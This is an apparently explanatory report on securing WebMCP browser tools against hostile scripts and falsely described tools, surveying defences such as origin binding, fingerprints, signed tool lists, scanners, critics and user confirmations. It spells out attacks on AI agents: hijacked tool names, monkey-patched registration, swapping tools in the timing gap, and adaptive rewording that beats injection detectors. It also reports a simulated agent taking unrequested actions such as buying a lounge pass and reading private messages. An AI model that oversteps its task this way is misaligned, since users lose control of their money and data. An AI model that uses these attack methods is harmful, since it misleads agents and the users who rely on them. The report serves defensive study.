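Browsers already have most of the information needed to identify who registered a tool. They record the origin and the document, and a browser that passes the shared test for stale tool objects also ties a call to one particular registration. They would need to add the source of the script behind the tool. When an agent calls a tool, the event that Chrome DevTools reports contains the tool's name, the frame and the input, but not the script.

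A browser could probably find out which file registered a tool. JavaScript engines keep track of which file each running function came from, which is why an error message can give a file name and line number. If the browser passed this information on, the agent in the shop example would see that order_check came from ads.example.

A file's address often doesn't identify its author. Developers commonly combine their own code and dozens of outside packages into one file, so a hostile package would have the same address as the developers' code. Cloudflare's bridge, which registers tools for Cloudflare's customers, also comes from the customer's address.

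One script can also register tools on behalf of another. According to W3C's minutes, Farolino told the W3C group on 5 March that if WebMCP had no method for listing tools, developers would probably use "monkey-patching", which means replacing a built-in function with their own. In this case, they would replace registerTool with a version that also keeps a list. Every tool on the page could then appear to come from the file containing the replacement. A hostile script could exploit the same weakness by altering text that the shop's code uses in a description, so that the shop's own file registers the false description.

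A source label would still expose an attacker who simply calls registerTool from a compromised advertising script, as in the example. But the agent would also have to know whether ads.example is supposed to offer tools in this shop, because a tool from another outside address, such as a chat supplier's, might be the shop's real support service. The shop could publish a list of sources allowed to register tools, but WebMCP doesn't provide a place for one.

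### What the origin-binding test measured

Lee and colleagues tested a simpler version of their idea, in which software recorded an origin when a tool was registered and refused any later registration of the same name from a different origin. The success rate fell to 0% for attacks that removed and replaced the genuine tool and for attacks that claimed its name first.

In an ordinary browser, this rule would have stopped neither attack, because the attacker's script and the site's script have the same origin. Lee and colleagues simulated the origins in the agent's software, which must have treated the attacker's script as a separate origin. The test therefore supports only the conclusion that refusing a script's registration works if something has already identified the script as an outsider's, which browsers can't yet do.

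The 0% for claiming a name first is hard to explain even in the simulation. If the attacker has already registered checkout, a rule against later registrations from other origins would block the shop's own registration and leave the attacker's tool in place. The paper doesn't explain how the defence dealt with this. Each name may have been assigned to an origin beforehand, in which case the simulation tested reserved names rather than a rule against later registrations.

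Another defence from the same paper may also have affected the hijacking results. To counter misleading descriptions, Lee and colleagues intercepted calls to third-party tools and restricted the arguments those tools could receive. They report that with the defences on, agents still called the target tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker. If this restriction also applied to the hijacking tests, an agent could have called the attacker's checkout tool and still counted as protected.

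A tool's name normally becomes free when the tool disappears, so in the removal attack the software must have kept a record of the shop's claim to the name after the attacker removed the shop's tool. Refusing the replacement would keep the customer's data safe, but it wouldn't restore the original, so the agent would have no checkout tool to call.

Lee and colleagues say that task completion was comparable to the baseline, but it isn't clear whether the baseline was a page without an attack or an attack without a defence. Agents completed fewer than a fifth of their tasks in the undefended hijackings, so a shop would want to know which baseline was used before adopting the defence, because losing agents' orders would also cost it money.

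### Keeping untrusted code from registering tools

A site can avoid some of these problems by keeping hostile code out of the document that holds its tools, and two established browser features help with this. With Content Security Policy (CSP), the site sends a header listing the sources its page may load scripts from, and the browser blocks scripts from all others. With Subresource Integrity (SRI), the site puts a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, next to a script's address. If the file changes, the hash no longer matches and the browser does not run the script.

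| Measure | What it stops | What it doesn't stop | Cost to the site | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | Scripts from sources that the site hasn't approved | An approved company's script that turns hostile | Keeping the list up to date | Available |
| SRI | A script file that someone has changed | A file that was hostile from the start, or further scripts that it loads | A new hash for every update | Available |
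| Third-party code in frames from other origins | Interference with the site's tools, and registration without permission | False tools from a frame that has permission | Rebuilding services that need to read the page | Available |
| Registering the site's tools before other scripts load | Later claims to the same names | Tools under other names, and scripts that run even earlier | Loading the tool code first | Available |
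| Names reserved in advance | Claims to those names by other scripts | Tools under other names | A way to identify the site's own scripts | An idea only |

In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the attacker had compromised a script that the site loaded on purpose, so CSP's list of allowed script sources wouldn't have stopped the attack. But CSP can also limit where scripts can send data. If a shop allowed only its own server and its payment company's, the attacker's tool couldn't send an order directly to an unknown server. The attacker might still get the data out another way, for instance through an approved company's server. Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

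A ban on scripts also may not stop form tools. Farolino (2026) reported in August that Chromium had received a request to turn off form tools in documents where scripting is disabled, because such a document could register tools and offer them to normal pages. CSP has a separate list of addresses to which forms may send data, which would be more useful against a stranger who posts a form tool in a shop's comments.

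SRI works well for files that rarely change, such as a particular version of a code library on a content delivery network. The polyfill in the experiments came from such a network, and a site that used it could specify one version and add a hash. SRI is a poor fit for advertising scripts because their suppliers update them without telling each customer. If the shop added a hash to its advertising script, its advertisements would stop working at the next update, and the shop would probably remove the hash.

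Frames offer the most protection of the measures available today, provided they load from a different origin than the shop's. A frame loaded from the shop's own address has the shop's origin and can register tools by default. Frames are also the only measure in the table that gives the agent better information, because a tool from a permitted frame is labeled with that frame's origin. But many chat windows and visitor counters work by reading the page around them. Inside a frame, they would need the shop to send them that information in messages, and a small shop may not have a developer who can set this up.

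Neither the May draft nor Chrome's guide of November 2026 includes a way to reserve tool names. With one, a shop could send the name "checkout" in a header before any script runs, but the browser would still have to recognise the shop's script when it registered the tool. The one-time code that CSP lets a site attach to the scripts it approves might help with this. The shop could also reserve a signed definition of the whole tool, not just its name.

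For now, a shop can get part of the benefit by registering its tools in the first script on the page. The rule against duplicate names then protects those names, as long as the shop keeps its tools registered and doesn't let other scripts reach the controllers that remove them. The tools' functions can be small and load the rest of their code only when an agent calls them. But agents will see a checkout tool even when the basket is empty, so the tool has to return a sensible error. Registering early also doesn't block order_check, because the shop never had a tool with that name.

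The agent can't see most of these precautions. A tool's record shows the same origin, https://shop.example, whether the shop has checked every script on the page or loads code from forty companies it knows little about. The browser has to read the page's CSP to enforce it, so it could give a built-in agent some of this information, but the draft doesn't include the policy in what browsers are expected to pass on.

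## How can an agent tell that a tool has changed since it was checked?

An agent can detect a change in a tool's record by saving a hash of the record when it plans and comparing it with a new hash just before the call. Changing even one character of the record produces a different hash. This method covers the description, schema and hints, but not the code behind the tool. It also can't detect a record that was false from the start.

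### Checking again before the call

Lee and colleagues recommend a check of this kind in their June study, though they didn't build or test it. Any removal, replacement or edit of a tool would cancel the agent's plan or make the agent check the tool again. In a WebMCP agent, it could work like this:

1. When the agent chooses a tool, its software saves the tool's record, a fingerprint of that record and the identity of the document that registered the tool.
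2. While the agent plans, the software listens for toolchange events and reads the tool list again after each one.
3. Immediately before the call, the software reads the tool's record once more and calculates a new fingerprint.
4. If the fingerprints match, the call goes ahead.
5. If they differ, the software drops the plan and the agent starts again from the new record. Any approval that the user gave for the old tool also lapses.

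Lee and colleagues propose comparing the tool's ID, owner, schema, annotations and capability. They don't mention the description, although it was the most effective single framing method in their main tests. A fingerprint should therefore include the description, along with the name and title.

The software has to write out the record the same way each time. Otherwise, two schemas with the same fields in a different order would produce different hashes. It also needs to keep the full record, because comparing hashes shows that something changed but not what.

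### A worked example

In Klepper and Beaufort's guide, getTools returns the record of a to-do tool called addTodo. The table shows part of that record, followed by two invented changes. A and B stand for the fingerprints.

| | When the agent planned | If the description changes | If the function changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| name | addTodo | addTodo | addTodo |
| description | "Add a new item to the to-do list" | "Add a new item and the user's email address to the to-do list" | "Add a new item to the to-do list" |
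| inputSchema | text (a string) | text (a string) | text (a string) |
| readOnlyHint | False | False | False |
| origin | https://example.com | https://example.com | https://example.com |
| Fingerprint | A | B | A |
| Function, which isn't in the record | Saves the item | Saves the item | Saves the item and sends a copy to another server |

When a tool's description changes, its fingerprint changes too, so the agent drops its plan. A change to the tool's function does more harm, but the agent never receives the function, so the fingerprint stays the same and the agent can't use it to detect the change.

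If a script changed the function's behaviour through a variable it uses, the browser would send no toolchange event. A script might instead remove addTodo and register a copy with the same record and a different function. The fingerprints would still match, but the browser would send a toolchange event, and a call tied to the original registration would fail.

A hash of the function's own code would detect changes to that code, but not to other code that the function calls, on the page or on the site's server.

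### Why the check and the call should be one operation

Even a check made immediately before the call leaves a short gap between the two. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for agents that control web pages by clicking and typing. They used nine test pages they had built and five real websites, all with content that changed while the agent was planning. On one page, an agent told to pay no more than $600 for a plane ticket read a price of $500, which then rose to $700. All ten agents in the study sometimes acted on outdated information.

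Jiang and colleagues then gave one agent a monitor that recorded changes to the page during planning and blocked the agent's action if it found any. The changes misled the agent in all 14 cases without the monitor, but never in ten runs of each case with it. Telling the agent to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, which suggests that the check belongs in the agent's software and not in its prompt.

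The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, but it left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the action. Jiang and colleagues tried to change the page during that gap in 1,000 runs for each of two timing strategies, and succeeded twice with one and three times with the other. A single attempt would therefore rarely work, but a script on a busy shop's page that tried it on every visiting agent might succeed with two or three in every thousand.

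The attacker in that test had to guess when the check would happen. An agent embedded in a WebMCP page makes its check by calling getTools, so a script on that page may not have to guess. A hostile script that had replaced getTools could swap the tool right after the check, or return the old record so that the check passed.

To close the gap, the browser has to compare the records and start the tool in one operation. The agent would send the expected fingerprint with the call, and the browser would run the tool only if the current record matched. Jiang and colleagues propose a similar browser command for clicks and other actions that would return an error on a mismatch so that the agent can look at the page again, but their experiments didn't include it.

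Chromium's August source code already includes the expected origin in calls between documents, and Chrome could send the expected fingerprint the same way.

The comparison would also have to happen in the process that runs the page, immediately before the tool's function starts. In that code, the main browser process checks the origin and then passes the tool's name to the page's process, and a script could replace the tool before the message arrives. With the later check, no other script on the page could intervene between the comparison and the function's start, because a page runs only one piece of JavaScript at a time.

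When a script registers a tool, tying each call to one registration gives much the same protection as comparing fingerprints. The shared test on Searchfox requires this for executeTool. Form tools still need the fingerprint comparison, because their schema can change without a new registration.

Neither method would have detected the rise in the ticket price, because a booking tool's record stays the same when a fare changes. The airline could add an argument to the tool for the highest acceptable price, and its server could refuse the booking if the fare exceeded that price.

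### Rug pulls and signed definitions

MCP developers have dealt with a slower version of this problem, known as a rug pull, in which a provider changes a tool after the user has approved it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes a wallpaper tool that a user allows to access the internet and change the desktop background. Weeks later, the provider changes its server code so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial files and uploads them. The tool's name and version number stay the same.

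ETDI, short for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, is their proposed extension to MCP:

1. The provider writes a definition with the tool's name, description, schema, version and required permissions, and signs it with a private key.
2. The user's software checks the signature with the provider's public key.
3. When the user approves the tool, the software stores the version and a hash of the definition.
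4. If the provider later offers a new version, or the hash changes under the same version number, the software asks the user to approve the tool again.

ETDI can also use OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to an account or service. A trusted identity service then issues a token tied to a specific version of the tool and its permissions.

These checks might not catch the wallpaper tool. If the provider changes only the code on its server, the definition, signature and hash all remain valid. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the server's API contract, a formal description of the requests the server accepts. But the server could process the same requests differently without changing the contract. The tool's permissions may offer better protection if the user's software enforces them, because the user never allowed the tool to read documents.

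Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that ETDI is feasible. They don't report how many attacks it stopped or how much delay it added.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) list 38 types of threat to MCP systems in *MCP-38* and make similar recommendations, which they didn't test. One threat is missing integrity verification, where a user's software can't confirm that a tool hasn't changed since the user approved it. Against this, they recommend signed definitions, stored hashes, fixed versions, a permanent log of changes and monitoring of how tools behave. Only monitoring could directly reveal changed code behind an unchanged definition.

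Shen and colleagues warn that an attacker could make software go back to an older tool version with a known flaw. The old version's signature would still be valid, so the software also has to check whether a version is out of date. ETDI leaves it to each system's policy whether to allow an older version, warn about it or block it.

### Why web pages are harder to pin

Pinning a tool means accepting it only while it matches a fingerprint approved earlier. Pinning suits MCP servers better than web pages. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a server's tool list may change over time or depend on the user's permissions, but it must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of another request.

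Both kinds of variation are normal on web pages. A checkout tool may depend on the customer's basket, and using one tool can make others appear, as in the business application described in *Feedback from a complex SaaS*.

Klepper and Beaufort describe experimental WebMCP support in three popular frameworks for building websites, React, Angular and Vue, which can tie a tool to one part of the page. In another of their examples, the page downloads its tools' names and descriptions from the site's server before registering the tools.

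A tool's record can also change for harmless reasons. A hotel's booking tool might list the dates with free rooms in its input schema, which would change as rooms are booked. A site might translate its descriptions or test two wordings on different visitors. Browser updates can also change records. Chrome added the debugging hint and the output schema during its trial, and both now appear in the records that getTools returns, even for tools that don't set them. An agent that fingerprinted the whole record would have found that every tool had changed. Fingerprinting only a fixed set of fields avoids this.

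If an agent alerted its user to each of these changes, the user would probably learn to ignore the alerts. Apparently no one has published a measurement of how often tool records change on honest sites. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements could trigger their monitor unnecessarily, but they don't report how often this happened.

False alarms are less disruptive within a single task, because the agent can usually read the new record and plan again without involving the user. Between visits, an agent could warn the user only about changes that affect safety. If a tool for deleting an account was marked as consequential last week but isn't today, the agent should ask the user before calling it. If only the wording has changed, the agent could review the description as if it were new, although this protects it no better against a false description than on its first visit.

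### A signed list of permitted tools

A signature shows who published a definition and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the definition is true. A dishonest shop can sign a description that presents a purchase as a price check.

Signatures are more useful on an honest site with a compromised advertising script, if the site keeps its private key on a server. If the page signed tools as it created them, the advertising script might be able to get its own tools signed.

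A site could instead publish one signed list of the tools it permits. WebMCP has no such list, but one would combine ETDI's signatures with the flexibility web pages need. The list would fix each tool's name, description and hints, and limit what else could vary. For example, a hotel could allow any dates in its booking tool's schema but no additional fields. The browser would fetch the list directly from the site's server, where scripts on the page couldn't change it, and ignore any tool that didn't match.

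The three approaches would respond differently to events on a shop's page:

| Event | Fingerprint saved earlier in the task | Fingerprints saved on an earlier visit | Signed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advertising script adds order_check | No fingerprint to compare | Flags an unknown tool | Blocks the tool |
| A script replaces checkout with a version that has a false description | Detects the change | Detects the change | Blocks the tool |
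| A script registers an exact copy of checkout before the shop does | Accepts the copy | Accepts the copy | Accepts the copy |
| The shop adds a gift-wrapping option to checkout | The agent plans again | False alarm | Accepts the tool if the shop has updated the list |
| The shop describes its own tool falsely from the start | Accepts the tool | Accepts the tool | Accepts the tool |

All three approaches accept the exact copy because none of them identifies the script that registered it.

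Much of this would work without a signature, since HTTPS already confirms that the list came from the site's server. A signature would add protection if an attacker took over that server but didn't have the signing key. The list would also need an expiry date, or the attacker could keep supplying an old list that permitted a tool the shop had since withdrawn.

Sites that change their tools often would have the most work, because each change would require a new list. A shopping platform could produce the lists for its merchants because it already controls the tools. But a small shop that forgot to update its list after a redesign could lose orders from agents without knowing why.

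### What a log could show afterwards

A log can help people find out what happened, but it doesn't stop a harmful call. Shen and colleagues list the lack of a built-in audit trail as one of 38 MCP threats. Lee and colleagues propose a log for WebMCP that records when tools are registered, removed, replaced, altered or called, but they didn't implement it either.

Developers can already collect much of this information with Puppeteer, a library for controlling Chrome from a program. Puppeteer's WebMCP guide describes four events:

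| Event | When it occurs | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| toolsadded | Tools appear on the page | The new tools |
| toolsremoved | Tools disappear | The removed tools |
| toolinvoked | The page or browser calls a tool | The tool and its input |
| toolresponded | The call ends | Whether it completed, failed or was cancelled, with the output or error message |

There is no separate event for replacing a tool, so the logging program has to match a removed tool with a new one of the same name and compare their records.

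Puppeteer can also help identify the script that registered a tool. In the copy of its source code hosted by Chromium, Puppeteer takes the script's address, line and column from the first entry in the stack trace that Chrome supplies with the tool. This trace lists the function calls that led to the tool's registration. For order_check, the log could therefore show the address ads.example. If another script had replaced registerTool, the first entry would probably point to that script instead, but Puppeteer keeps the full trace, so an investigator could look further down for the original caller.

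This information would be especially useful after a framing attack, which users may not notice. In the sales report example, the company could use a log to see that the agent sent the report to audit_logger before emailing the managers, and to find which script had registered that tool. It could then remove the script and search for other reports sent the same way.

If an agent followed a false rule in the description of a tool it never called, a list of its calls wouldn't be enough to find the cause. An investigator would need every tool description the agent could read at the time.

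A change to the function behind a tool could also go unnoticed, because the tool's record, input and output might all look normal. The browser's record of network requests might show that the page contacted an unfamiliar server, but it would not show what the site's own server did with the data.

The log has to be outside the page, where the page's scripts can't edit it. It would also contain sensitive information, since the inputs can include addresses, orders and complete reports. An agent's developer could keep full inputs for a short time and only fingerprints after that, but an investigator who arrived later couldn't see exactly what had leaked.

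Puppeteer's WebMCP support is experimental and requires Chrome 151 or later with a special setting turned on. It suits developers testing a site or running their own agents. People who use an agent in an ordinary browser will have such a log only if the agent or browser developer provides one.

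## What protects the user when a tool's description is false?

Suppose a shop registers a tool called show_price and describes it as "shows the price of an item", but the tool places an order. The shop registered the tool itself and hasn't changed it since, so the origin is correct and the fingerprint matches every time. To protect the user, the agent has to judge whether the description is believable, limit the harm a call can do, or ask the user first.

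### Fixed rules and a model's judgment

In June 2026, Chrome published guidance for agent developers that combines all of these approaches. It separates deterministic guardrails, which are fixed rules that ordinary software applies the same way every time, from probabilistic ones, which depend on a language model's judgment. A well-written description can sway a model but not a fixed rule. In practice the groups overlap, because several of the fixed rules need a model to supply part of the answer:

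| Measure | What ordinary software does | What a model decides | Likely effect on show_price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token limit | Rejects tool output that is too long | Nothing | None |
| Limiting origins | Blocks sites that aren't on a list | Often, which sites belong on the list | None, because the shop belongs there |
| Confirmation | Pauses and asks the user | Whether the description clearly rules out any change | Could stop the order, unless the agent believes that the tool is read-only |
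| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Whether to follow instructions in that text | Little |
| Scanning descriptions | Withholds text that the scanner flags | Whether the text is an attack | Little, because the description looks ordinary |
| Critic | Blocks calls that the critic rejects | Whether the call fits the user's request | Little, because the name fits |

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes how Chrome limits which origins its agent can access. For each task, a gating function that never reads web content approves one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The browser can then enforce these lists, for instance by hiding unrelated sites' frames from the agent. A model still judges whether a new site is relevant.

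Spotlighting tells the model to treat marked text as data and not to follow instructions in it. A developer can put the text between tags or encode it in Base64, which represents it as letters, digits and symbols. Chrome considers tags suitable for low risks, because an attacker might imitate the closing tag. It considers Base64 suitable for high risks, although the encoding makes the text about 33% longer.

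Both methods suit a tool's output better than its description. An agent can ignore an order to call a certain tool first, but it can't choose a tool without believing something about what each one does. The description of show_price contains no orders, so ignoring orders would not protect the user from it.

Even against planted instructions, spotlighting can fail once attackers adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fixed set of attacks succeeded about 1% of the time, but the rate rose above 95% after a program searched for better ones. The paper describes a version of spotlighting that uses markers, so the result may not apply fully to Base64.

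A critic is a second model that approves or rejects each call the agent plans. Under Chrome's guidance, the critic compares the user's request with the tool's name and arguments, usually without seeing the text that may have misled the agent. According to Parker, the critic in Chrome's own agent sees only information about the proposed action. If the critic keeps rejecting the agent's plans, the agent can hand control back to the user.

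The critic would probably approve a call to show_price, because the user wants to know a price, the name fits, and an item number is a reasonable argument. But the name also comes from the page, so even a model that doesn't see the description relies on the page's text. A critic is more useful when the arguments show that the description is false. If the agent planned to send show_price a passport number, the critic could flag the call because a price check doesn't need one. Chrome recommends this check too.

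### Would a length limit stop false descriptions?

Chrome for Developers advises sites to limit tool descriptions to 500 characters, parameter descriptions to 150 and names to 30, partly to avoid exceeding agents' own limits. An agent could enforce these figures as fixed limits.

Rejecting any tool with a description over 500 characters would have stopped the 1,203-word attack in the June study by Lee and colleagues. Truncating the description at 500 characters might not have, because the attacker's instruction was in roughly the first 40 words, which would normally fit within that limit. Truncation could even help the attacker, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the padded description better than a short one, and removing most of the padding leaves something close to the short version.

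No length limit would catch show_price, whose description is 26 characters long. A strict limit would also reject some tools with accurate descriptions, but the agent could use the page's buttons and forms instead. Microsoft tells sites to keep these available.

### Should a hint be able to remove a confirmation?

Chrome tells agents to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or readOnlyHint clearly indicates otherwise. This default is cautious, but the page can override it with a false hint.

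A safer rule would let hints add caution but never remove it:

| Tool | If hints can remove caution | If hints can only add caution |
|---|---|---|
| A purchase marked as consequential | The agent asks | The agent asks |
| A purchase with no hints | The agent assumes a change and can ask | The same |
| A flight search, truthfully marked read-only | The agent doesn't ask | The agent may ask unnecessarily |
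| show_price, falsely marked read-only | The agent may place the order without asking | The agent still assumes a change and can ask |

The stricter rule makes honest sites somewhat less convenient to use. To avoid asking the user before every flight search, the agent's software would have to decide when to skip confirmation without relying on the page. It could, for example, allow a call without asking if the user isn't logged in to the site and the arguments contain only what the user typed for this task. A tool with a false description could do relatively little harm in that case.

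Hints that call for caution are useful mainly on honest sites. A dishonest shop would leave consequentialHint off, so the agent can't treat its absence as a sign of safety.

The August system by Lee and colleagues compares a tool's description with its behaviour by watching network requests and page changes while the tool runs. It downgrades a tool that is described as read-only but contacts a server. The first call may already have done harm before the downgrade, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Applied literally, the rule would also downgrade a flight search correctly described as read-only, because the search has to contact the airline's server.

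### How well do description scanners work?

Chrome recommends scanning tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the agent calls any tool. In their August study, Lee and colleagues gave this job to a separate model that couldn't call tools itself, and compared it with simpler defences:

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 80 |
|---|---|
| None | 69 |
| Trust labels from the browser layer | 71 |
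| Software that strips descriptions without judging them | 25 |
| A model that reads and judges descriptions | 0 |

The labels didn't help because every script that registers a tool, including the attacker's, receives a valid credential. With the checking model, agents completed 56 of 80 tasks, compared with 61 when there was no malicious tool. That difference could easily be chance.

The result of 0 applies only to a fixed set of attacks. Lee and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the checking model's instructions and learned whether each attempt had worked. This attacker succeeded with 15 of 16 malicious descriptions, typically after one rewrite. Lee and colleagues propose holding every call until the checking model has examined all of the tool's metadata, including its name.

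Attackers can get past both commercial and open-source detectors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that two injection detectors classified almost every attack as safe, with high confidence, after the attacks were adaptively reworded. Nasr and colleagues got past Google's Model Armor, which Chrome's guidance names as an example, in more than 90% of attempts. Many of their successful attacks looked like ordinary business text, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block much harmless text. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having against unskilled attackers.

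Scanners that search for known patterns can be little better than guessing. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), Cisco's MCP scanner, using only its pattern rules, caught 15.9% of the sessions with tampered tools and wrongly flagged 16.3% of the clean ones. The analyser in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) detected 367 of 491 poisoned samples from *MCPTox*, or 74.7%, but that figure doesn't account for false alarms.

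Most of these scanners look for suspicious text, but a false description can be ordinary text. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) found that a model judging tools by their descriptions flagged powerful but legitimate tools and missed flaws in the code. A scanner can instead compare the description with the code, but this is hard to do well. In *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), Cisco's scanner made this comparison and reported two problems, both false alarms.

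*TRUSTDESC* (2026) instead generates a new description from the tool's code. An attacker who filled the code with flattering function and variable names gained no consistent advantage. A browser could try generating descriptions from a page's JavaScript, but not from the code on the shop's server.

Agents that browse the web are still rarely tested against attackers who adapt. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes such testing as limited in scope, so a low attack success rate against a scanner may only mean that no one has tried hard to beat it.

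### Restricting what a tool receives

A false description can mislead an agent without causing it to leak data. When Lee and colleagues restricted the arguments that third-party tools could receive, the success rates of the three main framing attacks fell to 0%, even though agents still called the malicious tool in most attempts.

A false description can mislead the agent without leaking data. In the sales report example, the description leads the agent to call audit_logger, but the attacker gets the report only if the agent includes it in the call. If software removes the report from the call before sending it, the attacker learns little more than that an agent called the tool. The software doesn't need to detect that the description is false, so a more convincing description doesn't help the attacker.

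Restricting data doesn't help when the action is the harm. If show_price actually places an order, it needs only an item number, which a real price check would also need. Restricting data also doesn't protect against a false rule in the description of a tool that the agent never calls, because the data goes to a genuine tool.

The defence also depends on the software identifying third-party tools, and the origin label doesn't identify a tool as third-party when it comes from an advertising script in the shop's page. Nor does the defence cover a false tool from the shop itself, which isn't third-party. It could also hamper honest services, since a delivery company's tool may need the address that the software withholds. Lee and colleagues haven't measured this effect in real use.

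An agent could instead limit the data it sends to every tool, whoever registered it. Lee and colleagues recommend that tools declare what data they need and where they send it. A page can supply a false declaration, but the agent's software could still enforce it as an upper limit. If show_price declares that it needs a ten-digit item number, the software can refuse to send anything else, such as a sales report. A report would fit in a free-text field called "notes", so the agent could treat such fields with more suspicion.

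### Testing and watching a tool's behaviour

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, test an MCP tool before trusting it with real data. Their system has three stages:

1. Before the first real call, a model makes trial calls with invented data and judges whether the results match the description.
2. During a call, the software confines the tool to approved files and network addresses and records what it does.
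3. After several calls, a model compares the tool's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour.

Across 76 malicious servers and six models, the average share of attacks that agents withstood rose from 10.05% to 95.30%. GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 2.35% of harmless servers, while Qwen3-235B wrongly flagged 29.41%. The trial calls used roughly 10 to 100 times as many tokens as the server's normal work. They caught only 2% to 55% of rug pulls, depending on the model, and the later stages caught most of the rest.

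The agents withstood every attack in a set designed to adapt to defences, but Zhou and colleagues list stronger protection against adaptive attackers as future work.

On a website, a trial call could do the damage it was meant to prevent. Trying out show_price would place an order, and trying out book_flight might book a flight. The agent can't limit its trials to harmless tools, because it doesn't know in advance which ones are harmless. *MCPShield* also assumes that the server runs on the user's side, where software can confine and watch it, but an agent can't confine or watch a shop's server.

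In *ShieldNet*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) examine the network traffic a tool produces instead of its description. They hid malicious code in tools from 139 real MCP servers, left the descriptions and results unchanged, and trained a small model to spot the extra traffic. The table compares the model with other detectors on servers that weren't in its training data. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

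| Detector | What it examines | F1 | Harmless tools wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldNet | Network traffic | 0.998 | 2.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Network traffic | 0.886 | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Network traffic | 0.897 | 26.5% |
| Best of three MCP scanners | Metadata | 0.028 | 4.5% |

The scanners did badly because the metadata contained nothing unusual. About 95% of the test cases were malicious, which inflates the F1 of any detector that flags many cases, so the last column is a better measure of how the two general-purpose models performed.

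In its default live mode, ShieldNet raised its alarm an average of 5.8 seconds after an attack had finished. A faster setting cut this delay to 0.4 seconds but raised false alarms from 2.9% to 16.5% of harmless runs. The alarm would therefore often come too late to prevent a first theft, though it could prevent a second.

For WebMCP, this approach looks more promising against an advertising script than against a dishonest shop. A script that sends a sales report to an unfamiliar server produces traffic that the task doesn't explain, although pages with advertising contact many servers anyway. If a shop's show_price tool places an order, the request goes to the shop's own server, just as a price check would. Yuan and colleagues don't cover malicious code on remote servers or delayed attacks, and they haven't tested the approach on web pages.

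### What confirmations cost, and what they catch

Asking the user is the last safeguard, but people approve many actions they never requested. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

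| | Asked about every action | Asked when a model wasn't satisfied | Asked according to the user's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of questions | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Participants who had to decide on every action still approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. Writing rules in advance gave less protection, mostly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved what the agent proposed. Being asked less often didn't make them more careful.

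Users are probably less protected against false descriptions than these results suggest, because Yan described each action accurately to everyone. If an agent asks "Show the price of this item?" before calling show_price, even an attentive user will agree. A better question would include the site's address and the exact data the agent is about to send, which the page can't falsify. But for show_price, these details would look harmless too.

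Some of the confirmations in Chrome's agent don't depend on a tool's description. According to Parker, the agent asks before it opens a listed sensitive site, such as a bank, and before it signs in with a saved password. Before a purchase, the agent tries to pause for permission or lets the user complete the last step, but it first has to recognise that a purchase is coming. It may miss one if the shop already has the customer's card details, because a falsely described tool such as show_price could place the order without opening a payment page.

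Asking the user fewer questions usually means trusting something else to sort the tools. Yan also tested a model that used tools' names, descriptions and schemas to sort them by consequence, such as spending or deleting. When several of a user's rules covered a tool, the strictest one applied. In a simulated ban on each kind of action, the model let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and it blocked 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The test used only ordinary metadata, with no deliberately misleading text.

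Lee and colleagues would ask the user only about tools their system marks as untrusted, to prevent fatigue, but they haven't evaluated this part of the design. A false tool with a valid credential wouldn't be marked as untrusted before its first call, so the user wouldn't be asked about that call. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that time pressure and fatigue affect how closely people watch an agent. Its recommendations include making important actions easier to review without constant interruptions, and separating what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

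There appears to be no published study of how people respond when an agent asks them to approve a falsely described WebMCP tool. Yan's participants had no real money or private messages at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own accounts. They also supervised the agent throughout, whereas someone who has delegated a purchase may answer an approval request while doing something else.
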